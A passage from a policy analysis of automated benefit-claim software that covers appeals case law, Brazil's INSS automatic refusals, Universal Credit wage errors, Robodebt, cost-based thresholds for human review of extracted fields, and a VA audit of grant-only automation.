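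An agency could also run an experiment without creating any errors. Staff would take the cases in which the software reports a missing document and open the original images for a random half before any letter went out, correcting the record if the document was there. The other half would get the usual letter. After the deadline, staff would check those cases too, identify everyone who had been asked for something they had already sent, and restore any benefits they had lost. The agency would log each call, upload and visit to distinguish people who stopped trying from those who, like Sheila Perdue, kept trying and failed. Because staff would correct the errors once the deadline passed, the experiment could measure only early drop-out.

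If 80 percent of people got SNAP by the deadline when staff found their documents in time, and 75 percent did when they got a mistaken letter, the agency would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If one in ten missing-document reports is wrong, the agency would need about 22,000 reports to find that many people, which a large state could collect fairly quickly. Misread wages don't produce missing-document reports, so to study those errors, staff would have to recheck a random half of the refusals for excess income before the letters went out.

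## Do appeals put the errors right?

No office decides every claim correctly, with or without software, and appeals exist partly for that reason. But appeals can justify accepting some intake errors only if most of the people wrongly refused do appeal, and if they win their money before the wait does serious harm. It also helps if the agency learns from appeals and stops repeating the mistake.

### The right to a hearing

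The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City had been ending people's welfare payments after an informal review and offering a full hearing only once the payments had stopped. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited. The city also had to tell her the reasons, let her speak to the official who decides, and let her challenge the evidence against her. The Court held that written objections weren't enough because many recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case.

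Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how far an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. It considered the risk fairly low, partly because disability decisions rest largely on doctors' written reports and recipients could see their file and reply to it. That reasoning is weaker if intake software has dropped one of the reports, because a recipient reading her file could notice the omission only if she knew what her doctors had sent.

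These cases concerned people already receiving a benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection. Denise, for example, could have a SNAP hearing but would get no food benefits while she waited.

### Why appeals reveal few errors

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw responded to *Goldberg* in a 1974 article, *The Management Side of Due Process*, arguing that hearings can't make a mass benefit programme accurate because few claimants ask for one and those who do aren't typical. Someone who is overpaid has no reason to appeal. A hearing also settles only one case, so the office that made the mistake may repeat it. Mashaw wanted agencies to look for errors themselves by regularly checking their decisions, much as state auditors do in SNAP and unemployment insurance.

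The share of wrongful denials that appeals correct is a product of three shares:

share corrected = share who notice × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

If half of wrongly denied claimants notice the error, a fifth of those appeal, and 70 percent of the appeals succeed, then the agency corrects 7 percent of its wrongful denials. Even if every appeal succeeded, it would correct only 10 percent.

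The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how often an agency is wrong. In *Eldridge*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed decisions. The higher rate leaves out people who didn't appeal, and the lower rate includes them but counts all the decisions they received as correct.

### Brazil's automatic refusals

Brazil has unusually detailed figures on appeals against automatic decisions. Its social security institute, INSS, pays pensions, maternity benefit and assistance to poor people who are old or disabled. In 2017 it began deciding some claims without staff, using software that compares a claimant's answers with government records, the most important of which is a national register of jobs and contributions.

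Accounts differ on whether the software reads documents. Nicolás and Sampaio (2024), in *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, repeat a statement by Dataprev, the state company that built the system, that the system reads several types of document by OCR. But according to the *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal Comptroller General (CGU), the automatic process checks only whether the claimant has attached a document in the right slot. It ignores the document's contents and anything filed under "other documents" or sent later. Brazil therefore offers little evidence about misread fields. But a document the software never opens affects the claimant in much the same way as one lost at intake.

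In 2022 the system granted 455,829 claims and refused 869,558. It had refused 204,275 the year before. The table compares how often people appealed against these refusals and against those made by staff, using CGU's figures for five types of benefit.

| Refusals in 2022 | Number | Appeals | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By staff | 2,076,402 | 149,545 | 7.2% |
| Automatic | 869,558 | 50,464 | 5.8% |
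| All | 2,945,960 | 200,009 | 6.8% |

Claimants did not appeal about 94 percent of the automatic refusals. That proves little by itself, because many of the refusals were probably correct. In nearly 242,000 cases, for example, a pension simulator had counted every job in the register and every job the claimant added, and the claimant still didn't qualify. The auditors accepted the logic of these refusals but objected that INSS should also have checked any corrections the claimant had asked for in the register, a step that instant refusals skipped.

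Anota Manaus, a regional news outlet, reports that the federal audit court found wrongful refusals in 10.94 percent of the automatic cases it examined from January to May 2024. At that rate, about 95,000 of the people refused automatically in 2022 would have been wrongly refused. Even if all 50,464 appeals came from people in this group, which is very unlikely, at least 44,000 of them would not have appealed. This is only a rough estimate because the error rate comes from a later year.

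The same court put wrongful refusals by staff at 13.2 percent in 2023. The software may therefore have been more accurate than the staff, although it may have handled easier cases. The low appeal rate is a problem whether the software or the staff made the error.

### A question about leaving work

Brazil's maternity benefit is only for women who stop working during their leave. From August 2022, the software refused anyone who answered no when asked whether there had been an *afastamento* from paid work since the leave began. The word can mean a temporary absence or a permanent departure, so a mother who planned to return to her job might answer no and be refused the benefit.

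Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the software made 51,883 of the 2022 refusals. Staff had seldom refused anyone for this reason, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a new mother is still working. CGU didn't establish how many of these women had stopped work, so the figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

Appeals on this ground rose twentyfold, from 259 to 5,181, making it the most common reason for appeals about maternity benefit. The rise was a useful warning, even though about 47,500 of the automatic refusals brought no appeal. But INSS was badly placed to act on it because, when the auditors visited, it had no quality control for automatic decisions and only one official regularly opened the dashboard that tracked them.

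INSS later reworded the question to ask whether the person "went without working" after the birth, adoption or other event. *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), a report by INSS's internal auditors, found that the problem remained in 2025. The auditors examined 50 automatic refusals of maternity benefit and found two women who had answered no, although the register showed that both had been on leave. The software hadn't checked the register. One woman applied again, and a member of staff approved her claim. The other was ineligible for a different reason, so INSS was right to refuse her claim but gave the wrong reason.

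### Records that claimants can't see

Checking the register wouldn't always help, because it has many faults. Nicolás and Sampaio report that the federal audit court found 24,306,894 entries with incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information. The court also found that people could change the register without leaving a history. Some of these faults may be harmless, but a job with no end date can make someone who left it years ago look employed.

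This can hurt disabled people who apply for assistance. In 2022 the software refused 120,220 of them because they appeared to have a job. The notice said that a job was still listed as open but not which one, and the file didn't include the register entry. Someone whose former employer never recorded his departure would have had to guess which job he needed to prove he had left.

Many of these refusals rested on paid work, including informal work, that people had declared in a separate register of poor households. On 30 December 2022 the government decided that such a declaration was no longer enough on its own to refuse someone. In January 2023 the software refused 28 people on this ground, down from an average of about 10,000 a month in 2022. But people INSS had already refused still had to apply again, appeal or go to court.

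INSS refused Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker, a pension in February 2025 because its system listed her as a man, according to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025). She was 55, the age at which women who do rural work can retire, while men have to wait until 60. De Brito can't read, so her daughter filed the claim. INSS approved it in March, but only because de Brito knew someone at the farm workers' confederation who took her case to the institute's directors.

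An ordinary appeal took 278 days on average, according to INSS. If de Brito had filed one on 1 March, she might have waited until December. Winning doesn't always restore all the money. Under the rules CGU quotes, if a claimant first supplies a document on review or appeal, it affects payment only from that day. A claimant whose document the system had ignored would therefore need to show that she had sent it the first time.

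### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2025, INSS decided 543,419 claims automatically across six types of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, or 52 percent. In 2022 it refused about two-thirds, but the 2025 figures leave out disability assistance, which accounted for more than half of the automatic refusals in 2022. Rest of World reports a clearer improvement in rural workers' claims, where refusals fell from about 53,400 in January 2024 to 34,300 a year later.

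The internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals. In 110 of them, INSS had relied on an answer that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or the register. The rate was highest for survivors' pensions, at 46 of 60 cases. In one of these, an adult applying on behalf of an 11-year-old had to say whether he was a representative, and the form then asked about "your" relationship to the dead person. He gave his own relationship, as a child over 21, and the software refused the pension. The auditors said that people in his position could get a proper review only by giving untrue answers.

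Some refusal letters gave a misleading reason. Applicants for survivors' pensions were told that their documents didn't prove they had lived with the dead person as a couple, although the software hadn't looked at them. In 241 of the 261 files, INSS had left out at least some of the system extracts that its general rules require. A separate sample covered 36 refusals of a pension for children with Zika syndrome. Their parents had to answer the question "Did you opt for B60?", which used INSS's internal code for the pension, and 24 answered no. None of the 36 refusals gave a reason.

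Many people applied again instead of appealing. In the larger sample, 78 of the 261 did so, and 24 of them made at least two new claims. One person made ten requests in six months. INSS reversed its decision in 15 cases, each time after a staff member reviewed the new claim. An appeal rate leaves out anyone who only reapplied, so it understates how many people dispute a refusal. An INSS spokesperson told Rest of World that some users file repeatedly in the hope of a different result, which is understandable if the first result came from a confusing question.

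Even people whose claims succeeded could have reason to complain. The auditors compared 60 automatic pension awards with the estimates that claimants had seen when they applied. The award was lower than the estimate in 29 cases and higher in 20. One claimant was awarded R$2,539 a month after seeing an estimate of R$5,776. The estimates counted every recorded job, but the awards counted only jobs with no unresolved queries, and INSS didn't give claimants a chance to resolve the queries first. Some of the 29 claimants with lower awards may not have been underpaid, since some of the queried jobs might have failed a check.

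INSS aimed to decide 55 percent of claims automatically by the end of 2025, and that share was its only performance indicator for the system. A wrongful refusal therefore counted towards the target as much as a correct one. In January 2026 the auditors told INSS to track repeat claims and reversed decisions, and gave it 180 days to carry out all their recommendations. JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that the federal audit court also examined the system and found that it had only partly achieved its goals, which include shorter queues.

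### Wages reported to Universal Credit

Britain's Universal Credit shows what happens when claimants do notice an error. Its payments change each month with a person's earnings, which employers report to the tax authority and the tax authority passes to the Department for Work and Pensions. Claimants don't have to send in pay stubs, so intake software can't misread them, but an employer's mistake directly affects the claimant's benefit.

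A claimant can lose money if her employer reports her wages in the wrong month, even if the total is right. Suppose a mother qualifies for £900 a month before the department counts her wages. She can earn £400 a month without losing any benefit, and loses 55p for each pound above that. If she earns £1,000 a month, she should get £570 a month, or £1,140 over two months. If her employer reports nothing for May and £2,000 for June, she gets £900 for May and £20 for June. She is £220 short because she got the benefit of the £400 allowance in only one of the two months.

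For *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) interviewed 44 claimants in Scotland, including a woman they call Tess. Her employer failed to report her wages one month and reported double the next. Tess contacted her employer, the department and the tax authority, but none of them got her payment recalculated. At one point she received £100 and had to apply for an emergency grant. This was the third time her employer's mistake had reduced her benefit.

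Another claimant, Amy, noticed that her account showed no earnings for a month she had worked. The department wouldn't consider her payslips and told her to wait for the tax authority's data to change. She set the extra money aside in case she had to repay it. Such disputes took about two months, and some claimants borrowed money or used food banks in the meantime. The regulations allow the department to depart from the tax authority's figure when it is wrong, so officials could lawfully have considered Amy's payslips.

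The researchers recruited with the help of food banks and community centres, so they probably met more people in difficulty than a random sample would include. Some interviewees preferred the new system. One, Pete, said the older tax credits had required constant estimates and updates. The interviews show that someone can see a wage error, have proof of it and still be unable to correct it, but they can't show how common these errors are.

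Court cases have fixed part of a related problem, in which the employer reports wages correctly but two paydays fall in the same assessment month. In *Johnson* (2020), four single mothers with monthly wages challenged the department's refusal to adjust for this. The Court of Appeal found the refusal irrational, and the government changed the regulations for people paid monthly. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), the same court rejected a challenge by a woman who was subject to the benefit cap in most months because she was paid every four weeks.

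The difference still affected people Bennett and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023. Fiona, who was paid every four weeks, didn't understand why her benefit had disappeared one month and ended up £600 behind on her rent. A successful test case can change a rule for thousands of people who never appealed, but an individual appeal seldom does. A test case may take years, though, and it helps only those whose problem matches the case.

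### Three larger failures

In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, the tax authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or because a parent hadn't paid all of her own share of the childcare costs. It asked parents for more evidence without making clear what was missing, and it stopped payments to one group of about 300 families before investigating them. Parents did appeal, but appeals were of little use against small faults while judges thought the law required the harsh result. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the courts had also failed to protect the families.

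The errors in Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt came mainly from matching and calculation, not document reading. They are relevant here because both systems left people to disprove a computer's conclusion.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's software compared claims with employers' wage records and sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two could look as if she had worked throughout. The system sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could find fraud when someone didn't reply within ten days. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 93 percent of them.

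Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had rightly claimed benefits. To disprove the resulting debt, he might have to find payslips from several years earlier. The government eventually gave up about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

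Some Australians did appeal and win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average didn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and those decisions didn't bind the government in other cases. The government didn't challenge the ruling, but it kept using averages for more than two years. The appeal exposed the fault in the whole scheme but corrected only one person's debt, which is an extreme case of Mashaw's point.

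### Reasons, data, payments and proof

The five cases differ in what went wrong, but in each of them people needed much the same things to challenge the result.

| Case | Was the reason given? | Was the data shown? | Did payment continue? | Who had to produce proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Usually, but some reasons were missing or misleading | Often only in part | No, because most people were applying for the first time | The claimant |
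| Universal Credit | Partly, through a monthly breakdown | The wage total, but not where an error began | At the wrong amount until someone corrected the data | The employer, through the tax authority |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Often unclear | Often only in part | Often not | The parents |
| Michigan unemployment | Often too late or too vague | Often not | No, and the state could take wages and tax refunds | The person accused |
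| Robodebt | Partly, as a gap between two income figures | The annual income, but often not how averaging created the debt | The agency could deduct the debt from current benefits | The person said to owe money |

Giving a reason for a refusal is easy, but it doesn't achieve much alone. When Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) checked 65 refusals from January 2023, every file gave a clear reason and explained how to appeal. But a disabled applicant still couldn't tell from this which job he supposedly had. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes between understanding a decision and having the evidence to challenge it. Among 168 legal cases about algorithms in several countries, challengers won 1 of the 11 resolved cases in which they had no access to evidence, and 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some.

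The gap doesn't show that access caused the wins. People with strong cases are more likely to find a lawyer and obtain evidence, and 17 of the cases without access were still unresolved. One researcher did all the coding and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which made strong cases more likely to be counted as having access. Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly explains part of the pattern.

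Stewart proposes letting people change one input and see whether the decision changes, without seeing the software itself. Brazil already has a similar tool for pensions, a simulator where people can edit their work history and see whether they would qualify. A tool like this for the maternity form would show a woman, before she sent it, that answering "no" would lead to a refusal. It would help less with an omitted page, because Denise wouldn't know which input to change.

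Continued payment protects people better while they wait, but it does nothing for first-time applicants such as de Brito and Denise.

Correcting an error also depends on who has to produce the proof. In Universal Credit, Amy could see the wrong figure and had payslips to disprove it, but the department would accept a correction only through her employer and the tax authority. Robodebt put a heavier burden on people, who were asked for payslips they might have thrown away years before. Errors in document intake should be easier to put right, because the agency often still has the original file and can check it before asking the claimant for proof.

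## Which errors should an intake system be allowed to make?

No agency has the staff time to check every field of every claim against the original file. Some of the intake software's unchecked readings will be wrong, so the agency has to decide which errors to risk. That decision depends on how often the software makes each kind of error, how serious the consequences are, and who bears them.

### What an error costs, and to whom

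The person who pays for an error first isn't always the one who pays in the end.

| Cost | Who pays first | Who may pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | Taxpayers | The claimant, if the agency wants the money back |
| Underpayment | The claimant | Often nobody else, because nobody notices |
| Wrongful denial | The claimant | The agency, if she appeals or applies again |
| Staff review | The agency | Other claimants, who wait longer |
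| Claimant's time | The claimant | The agency, which has to answer her calls |
| Debt recovery | The claimant | The agency, which has to pursue the debt |

A $60 overpayment costs taxpayers as much as a $60 underpayment costs Denise, the home care aide whose pay stubs lost their second pages. But $60 is most of a week's food for her family, while a household on $200,000 a year would hardly notice it. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income, meaning that the more money a person has, the less each extra dollar benefits her.

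Some economists allow for this by weighting a household's losses:

weight = (median income ÷ household's income)^ε

Here ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which advises British officials on comparing present and future benefits, lists estimates of ε of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and uses 1.0. Those values give weights of 2, 2.5 and 2.8 for a household on half the median income, and 4, 6 and 8 for one on a quarter of the median.

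American courts weigh similar things without putting numbers on them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Supreme Court balanced the claimant's loss, the risk of error and the public cost. The Court acknowledged that someone wrongly cut off from disability benefits could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. But it gave this loss less weight than the loss of welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, because disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need and a person who lost it might qualify for other help. By that reasoning, a household that loses SNAP has a stronger claim to protection, since it had to be poor to qualify.

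The Court didn't turn its test into a formula, and it said that financial cost alone doesn't determine what procedure the Constitution requires. But an agency needs a number to set a threshold for its software.

### When to send a reading to a person

Engineers say a system has a "reject option" when it can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for using one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the system should decline when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when it has more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

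That version treats all errors as equally costly, which they aren't in a benefit claim. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the more general principle: list the cost of every possible outcome, then choose the option with the lowest expected cost. For a single field, the agency needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the software read the field correctly.
- *q* is the share of misreadings that hurt the claimant.
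- *C_u* is the average cost of an error against the claimant.
- *C_o* is the average cost of an error in her favour.
- *C_r* is the cost of having a person check the reading.

The reading is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. A wrong reading costs *C_u* a fraction *q* of the time and *C_o* the rest of the time. If the person who checks it always gets it right, the agency should accept the reading unchecked only if

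(1 − p)[q·C_u + (1 − q)·C_o] < C_r

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the highest error rate the agency should tolerate:

1 − p < C_r ÷ [q·C_u + (1 − q)·C_o]

These numbers are illustrative. A check takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time at $30 an hour, so *C_r* is $5. An average error against a claimant costs her $120 in benefits she never gets back and takes seven hours of her time, worth about $80 at Denise's wage. That comes to $200, and a weight of 2 makes *C_u* $400. An average error in her favour costs $40 in public money that the agency never recovers and $20 in work to recover the rest, so *C_o* is $60. Half of all misreadings hurt the claimant, so *q* is 0.5.

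5 ÷ (0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 60) = 5 ÷ 230 ≈ 2.2%

The agency should therefore accept a reading unchecked only if it has at least a 97.8 percent chance of being right. An agency that counted only overpayments would leave out *C_u*:

5 ÷ (0.5 × 60) = 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 16.7%

An agency that counted only its own costs would accept readings with nearly a one in six chance of being wrong. If 10,000 readings each had a 10 percent chance of error, checking them all would cost the agency $50,000. Accepting them all would lead to 500 errors in claimants' favour, costing the agency $30,000, and 500 against them, costing claimants $200,000. The agency would therefore save $20,000 by not checking. States have some incentive to do this, because the payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials.

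### How the limit changes

The table shows the tolerable error rate for other values of *q* and *C_u*, with *C_r* still at $5 and *C_o* at $60.

| Cost of an error against the claimant | A quarter of errors hurt her | Half hurt her | Three-quarters hurt her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| $400 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| $1,000 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

An agency can often tell whether an error would help or hurt a claimant, because the rules engine can work out the result before anyone relies on it. If a reading wrongly puts Denise over the income limit, the error almost certainly hurts her, and with *q* at 1, the limit on uncertainty is 1.25 percent. If the reading gives her the largest benefit available to a household of her size, a mistake can only be in her favour, and with *q* at 0, the limit on uncertainty is 8.3 percent. The agency can therefore accept much more uncertainty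 when it grants a full benefit than when it reduces or refuses one. This is the main argument for grant-only automation, in which software may approve a claim but must send every other claim to a person.

The limit should also depend on the field, because it would waste a caseworker's time to check details like the spelling of an employer's street. If only one in ten misreadings of a field affects the benefit, the average cost of a misreading falls from $230 to $23, and the agency can tolerate an error rate of about 22 percent.

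The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she catches only 80 percent of errors, each $5 check does less good, and the limit rises to 2.7 percent. An agency with careless reviewers would usually do better to improve the review, for instance by showing the reviewer the original image beside the reading, than to check less, as the rule implies it should.

The limit also applies to each reading, not to the whole claim. If all 30 fields in a claim were exactly at the limit and errors were independent, only 51 percent of claims would have no errors, so most readings should be well within the limit.

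### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule depends on *p*, but the agency has only the software's estimate of it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

If the software rates 10,000 readings as 98 percent likely to be right, they pass the test, and the agency expects 200 errors, half of them against claimants. If the software is actually right only 90 percent of the time, there are 1,000 errors, and 500 go against claimants instead of 100. Each unchecked reading then has an expected cost of $23, compared with $5 for a check. A score that is too low does less damage. If the software is right 99.5 percent of the time but reports 95 percent, each unnecessary check wastes just under $4.

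Errors of this size are realistic. Kumar measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a system reports and how often it is right. The gap was 24.5 percentage points for GPT-4o's average token probability and 16.3 points when the model rated its own confidence. Kumar's combined score was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its gap was still 19.9 points. Adjusting the scores against documents with known answers reduced the gap to 3.4 points and barely changed the ranking. A vendor could truthfully advertise excellent ranking even if the fields its system scores at "98 percent" are right at a quite different rate. The test set had only 267 fields, so the exact figures are uncertain.

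A stricter error limit also means staff must check more fields. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* measured how many fields a business could accept unchecked while keeping errors among them to 5 percent. Using the models' own stated confidence, it could accept at most 1.5 percent of fields. With a score that combined image quality, page layout and a second model's reading, it could accept 28 percent of fields on real invoices, 41 percent on advertising order forms and 68 percent on synthetic invoices. A limit of 2.2 percent would let fewer through. But a benefit office might be able to accept many more, because the models got only a little over half of the real invoice fields right, and the best systems do far better on payslips.

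Scores can also stop working when the documents change. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to mark where on the page each value came from, and a second one to score both the value and its location. On familiar kinds of documents, the value score rated 0.940 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new kinds of documents, it fell to 0.611 for shareholding notices and 0.783 for foreign-agent registrations. Labelling about 120 fields from the new documents largely repaired the location score, which rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one set and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

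An agency could easily label 120 fields whenever a form changes, but that is too few to confirm a 2.2 percent limit. At that error rate, the sample would typically contain only two or three errors. Even if the agency found none, the true rate could still be about 2.5 percent.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a useful precaution called novelty rejection, in which a system makes no prediction for any case too unlike its training data. An intake system could use this to send an employer's handwritten note straight to a person, even if the software gave its reading of the wage a high confidence score.

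### An error profile for intake

These calculations suggest an error profile that an agency could write into a contract and test. The percentages come from the illustrative costs above, so each agency would have to calculate its own.

| What the software reports | Likely harm if it is wrong | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| A wage that supports the full benefit | Overpayment and later debt | Accept it if the chance of error is below 8.3% |
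| A wage or expense that lowers the benefit | Underpayment | Accept it only below 1.25%, and show the claimant the figure |
| Anything that would lead to a refusal | Wrongful denial | Send it to a person |
| A missing document, after the claimant has sent something | Repeat request, then procedural denial | Have a person search the file |
| An employer's street address | Usually none | Accept it |

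Engineering research also gives some support for separate limits. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that when probability estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each category balances errors and rejections better than Chow's single threshold. The tests used satellite-type sensor images, so the result supports the idea of separate thresholds more than any particular threshold value.

The agency also needs to apply its limits to groups of claimants, because the overall error rate can be acceptable while the rate for one group is too high. Suppose 10 percent of claimants send handwritten pay stubs, and the software misreads a wage on 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is 1.9 percent, which is within the limit, but the rate for people with handwritten stubs is more than four times the limit. *Eldridge* is little help to them, because the Court judged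 procedures by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

A person should review the original documents before any refusal and have enough time to read them. The cost rule alone would let software refuse people whenever its chance of error was below 1.25 percent, but a confidence score doesn't account for a page that the software dropped, which may be the page that proves the claimant is eligible. If the score is wrong, the software can also repeat the same mistake and refuse thousands of people before anyone notices, and few of them will appeal.

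First requests for a document are different. If the letter is a mistake, answering it might take Denise two hours, worth about $45 after weighting. Leaving aside people who give up, a $5 search of the file before each letter is worthwhile only if more than 11 percent of the letters are mistaken. An agency with a lower rate could reasonably send the first letter automatically. If the software still finds nothing after a claimant has replied, the agency is much more likely to have lost something, so a person should search the file before asking again.

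The case for searching before a closure is stronger. If a wrongful closure costs $400, a $5 search pays for itself when more than one closure in 80 involves a document the agency already has. The search should cover the original uploads, other cases with similar names, and folders for unsorted mail, because a search of the case record would only repeat the software's mistake.

When the agency shows claimants the extracted fields, it should ideally mark where on the page each value came from, as Harikrishnan and colleagues' system does. Denise could then see if the software had taken her wage from the wrong line. The agency shouldn't treat silence as agreement, or use it against someone who finds the error later.

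The agency should regularly check a random sample of refusals and abandoned claims. If it finds no wrongful closures in a random sample of 240, it can be 95 percent confident that the wrongful closure rate is below 1.25 percent. To check each group separately, it would need a random sample of 240 from each. For abandoned claims, staff would have to call some of the claimants as well as read their files.

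### Grant-only automation at the VA

The VA already uses a version of grant-only automation for some claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly, tax-free payment to the families of people who died in military service or from an illness or injury connected to it. The software extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies fixed rules. If the claim passes, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and write the letter without human involvement. Claims that don't pass go to staff.

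The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of the roughly 8,100 grants the software made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but the review estimated that at least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million.

Those figures are deliberately cautious. The reviewers found payment errors in 9 of the 160 cases. Their central estimates were 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million. With so few errors in the sample, the true number of decisions could be anywhere from 124 to 713.

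Some errors favoured the claimant. The software granted benefits for deaths from conditions unrelated to military service, and in some cases it didn't verify that the claimant was eligible. It also sometimes chose the wrong start date or left out extra money for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver, which could leave a family with less than it was owed. The $2.7 million includes both underpayments and overpayments. A system that can only approve claims can therefore still hurt claimants by approving the wrong amount.

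The cost rule suggests that a person should have checked more of these grants. Spread over all 8,100 decisions, $2.7 million is about $336 each, and $6.7 million is about $825. Even the lower figure would justify spending 11 hours of a $30-an-hour employee's time on each decision if the check caught every error. Reviewers would miss some errors, and not every dollar paid improperly is a dollar of harm, but a short check of the cause of death, the claimant's eligibility and the start date would probably still pay for itself. Grant-only automation suits small payments that an agency can soon correct, but it is riskier for a pension that may continue for decades.

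At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters, nearly all of them, had a legal or procedural deficiency. Many of these deficiencies matter little to a family that got the right payment. About 6,500 internal summary sheets, for example, listed information in the wrong order. More seriously, most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 letters left out findings in the family's favour, such as that the veteran's service qualified. Those findings generally bind officials who look at the claim later. A widow who suspects that her start date is wrong also needs to know which documents the VA used and when it received them.

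An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020. The VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the software was still making the same omission in late 2025. The VA's quality checks were unlikely to catch it because the checklist for automated claims covered the result but left out most of the letter. VA officials replied that they use the checklists for manual claims to look for variation between employees, which software doesn't have. That is true, but software can repeat one mistake in every letter, so checking even a few letters should have found this one.

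The VA maintained that the decisions met all legal requirements, though its own quality staff agreed with the reviewers about the errors. The web page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* shows that the recommendations on the checklist and on the VA's plan for Congress closed on 8 July 2026. The main recommendation, on making decisions and letters comply with the law, was still open as of August.

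The plan for Congress had come up because the 2022 PACT Act says that automation of VA claims "should not be end-to-end". The VA's lawyers read this as an aspiration that doesn't forbid automatic payment of some survivor benefits. The inspector general objected that the plan omitted the fact that such payments were happening.

The review sampled only grants, so it can't show whether grant-only automation is fair to people whose claims the software doesn't approve. In this system, unlike Brazil's, software alone never refuses a survivor's claim. But families with clear, standard documents may get their money quickly, while others wait for staff. Both groups would gain if the VA used the time it saved to decide the remaining claims faster, but those waiting for staff could wait longer than before if it cut staff instead. To show whether the system is fair, the VA would have to publish waiting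 times and refusal rates for the claims its software passes to staff, and compare automated grants with similar claims decided by staff, who also make payment errors.

### Delays for other claimants

One objection to more checking is that it burdens other claimants, who must wait longer. The Supreme Court made this point in *Eldridge*, warning that the cost of extra protection "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

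The cost rule can account for this by adding the harm from delay to *C_r*. If that harm equals the agency's own cost per check, *C_r* rises to $10 and the tolerable error rate to 4.3 percent. *C_r* would have to reach about $38 to justify the 16.7 percent error rate that an agency would accept if it counted only overpayments. That could happen in an office so overloaded that every extra task makes many people wait.

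An agency can limit the delay by checking only the fields that matter most. Suppose a state gets 100,000 applications a month, three fields in each largely determine the benefit, and a fifth of those fields need a check. The 60,000 checks would take 10,000 hours, or about 63 full-time employees, and cost $300,000. If the system misread one in 20 of the checked fields, the checks would prevent 3,000 errors that would have cost $690,000. The agency also recovers some of the staff time, because people whose documents it has read correctly don't need to call about them.

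### Fraud

Another objection is that people will take advantage of a system that accepts favourable readings more easily. The *Eldridge* Court had a similar worry about paying people until their hearing. It expected most of them to use such an attractive option and doubted that the government would recover much of the money from those who lost.

Confidence scores do not protect against fraud, because a forged pay stub may be legible. An agency that accepts legible documents without checking wages against employers' records could attract forgeries. It therefore needs separate fraud checks, including random checks of automatic grants, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check.

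Fraud also raises the cost of an error in the claimant's favour. If *C_o* were $600 instead of $60, the limit for accepting a reading that supports a full grant would fall from 8.3 percent to 0.8 percent. That would be a good reason to send many more grants to a person for review, but it wouldn't justify letting software refuse people, because the harm from a wrongful refusal would be unchanged.

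### Putting a price on a claimant's loss

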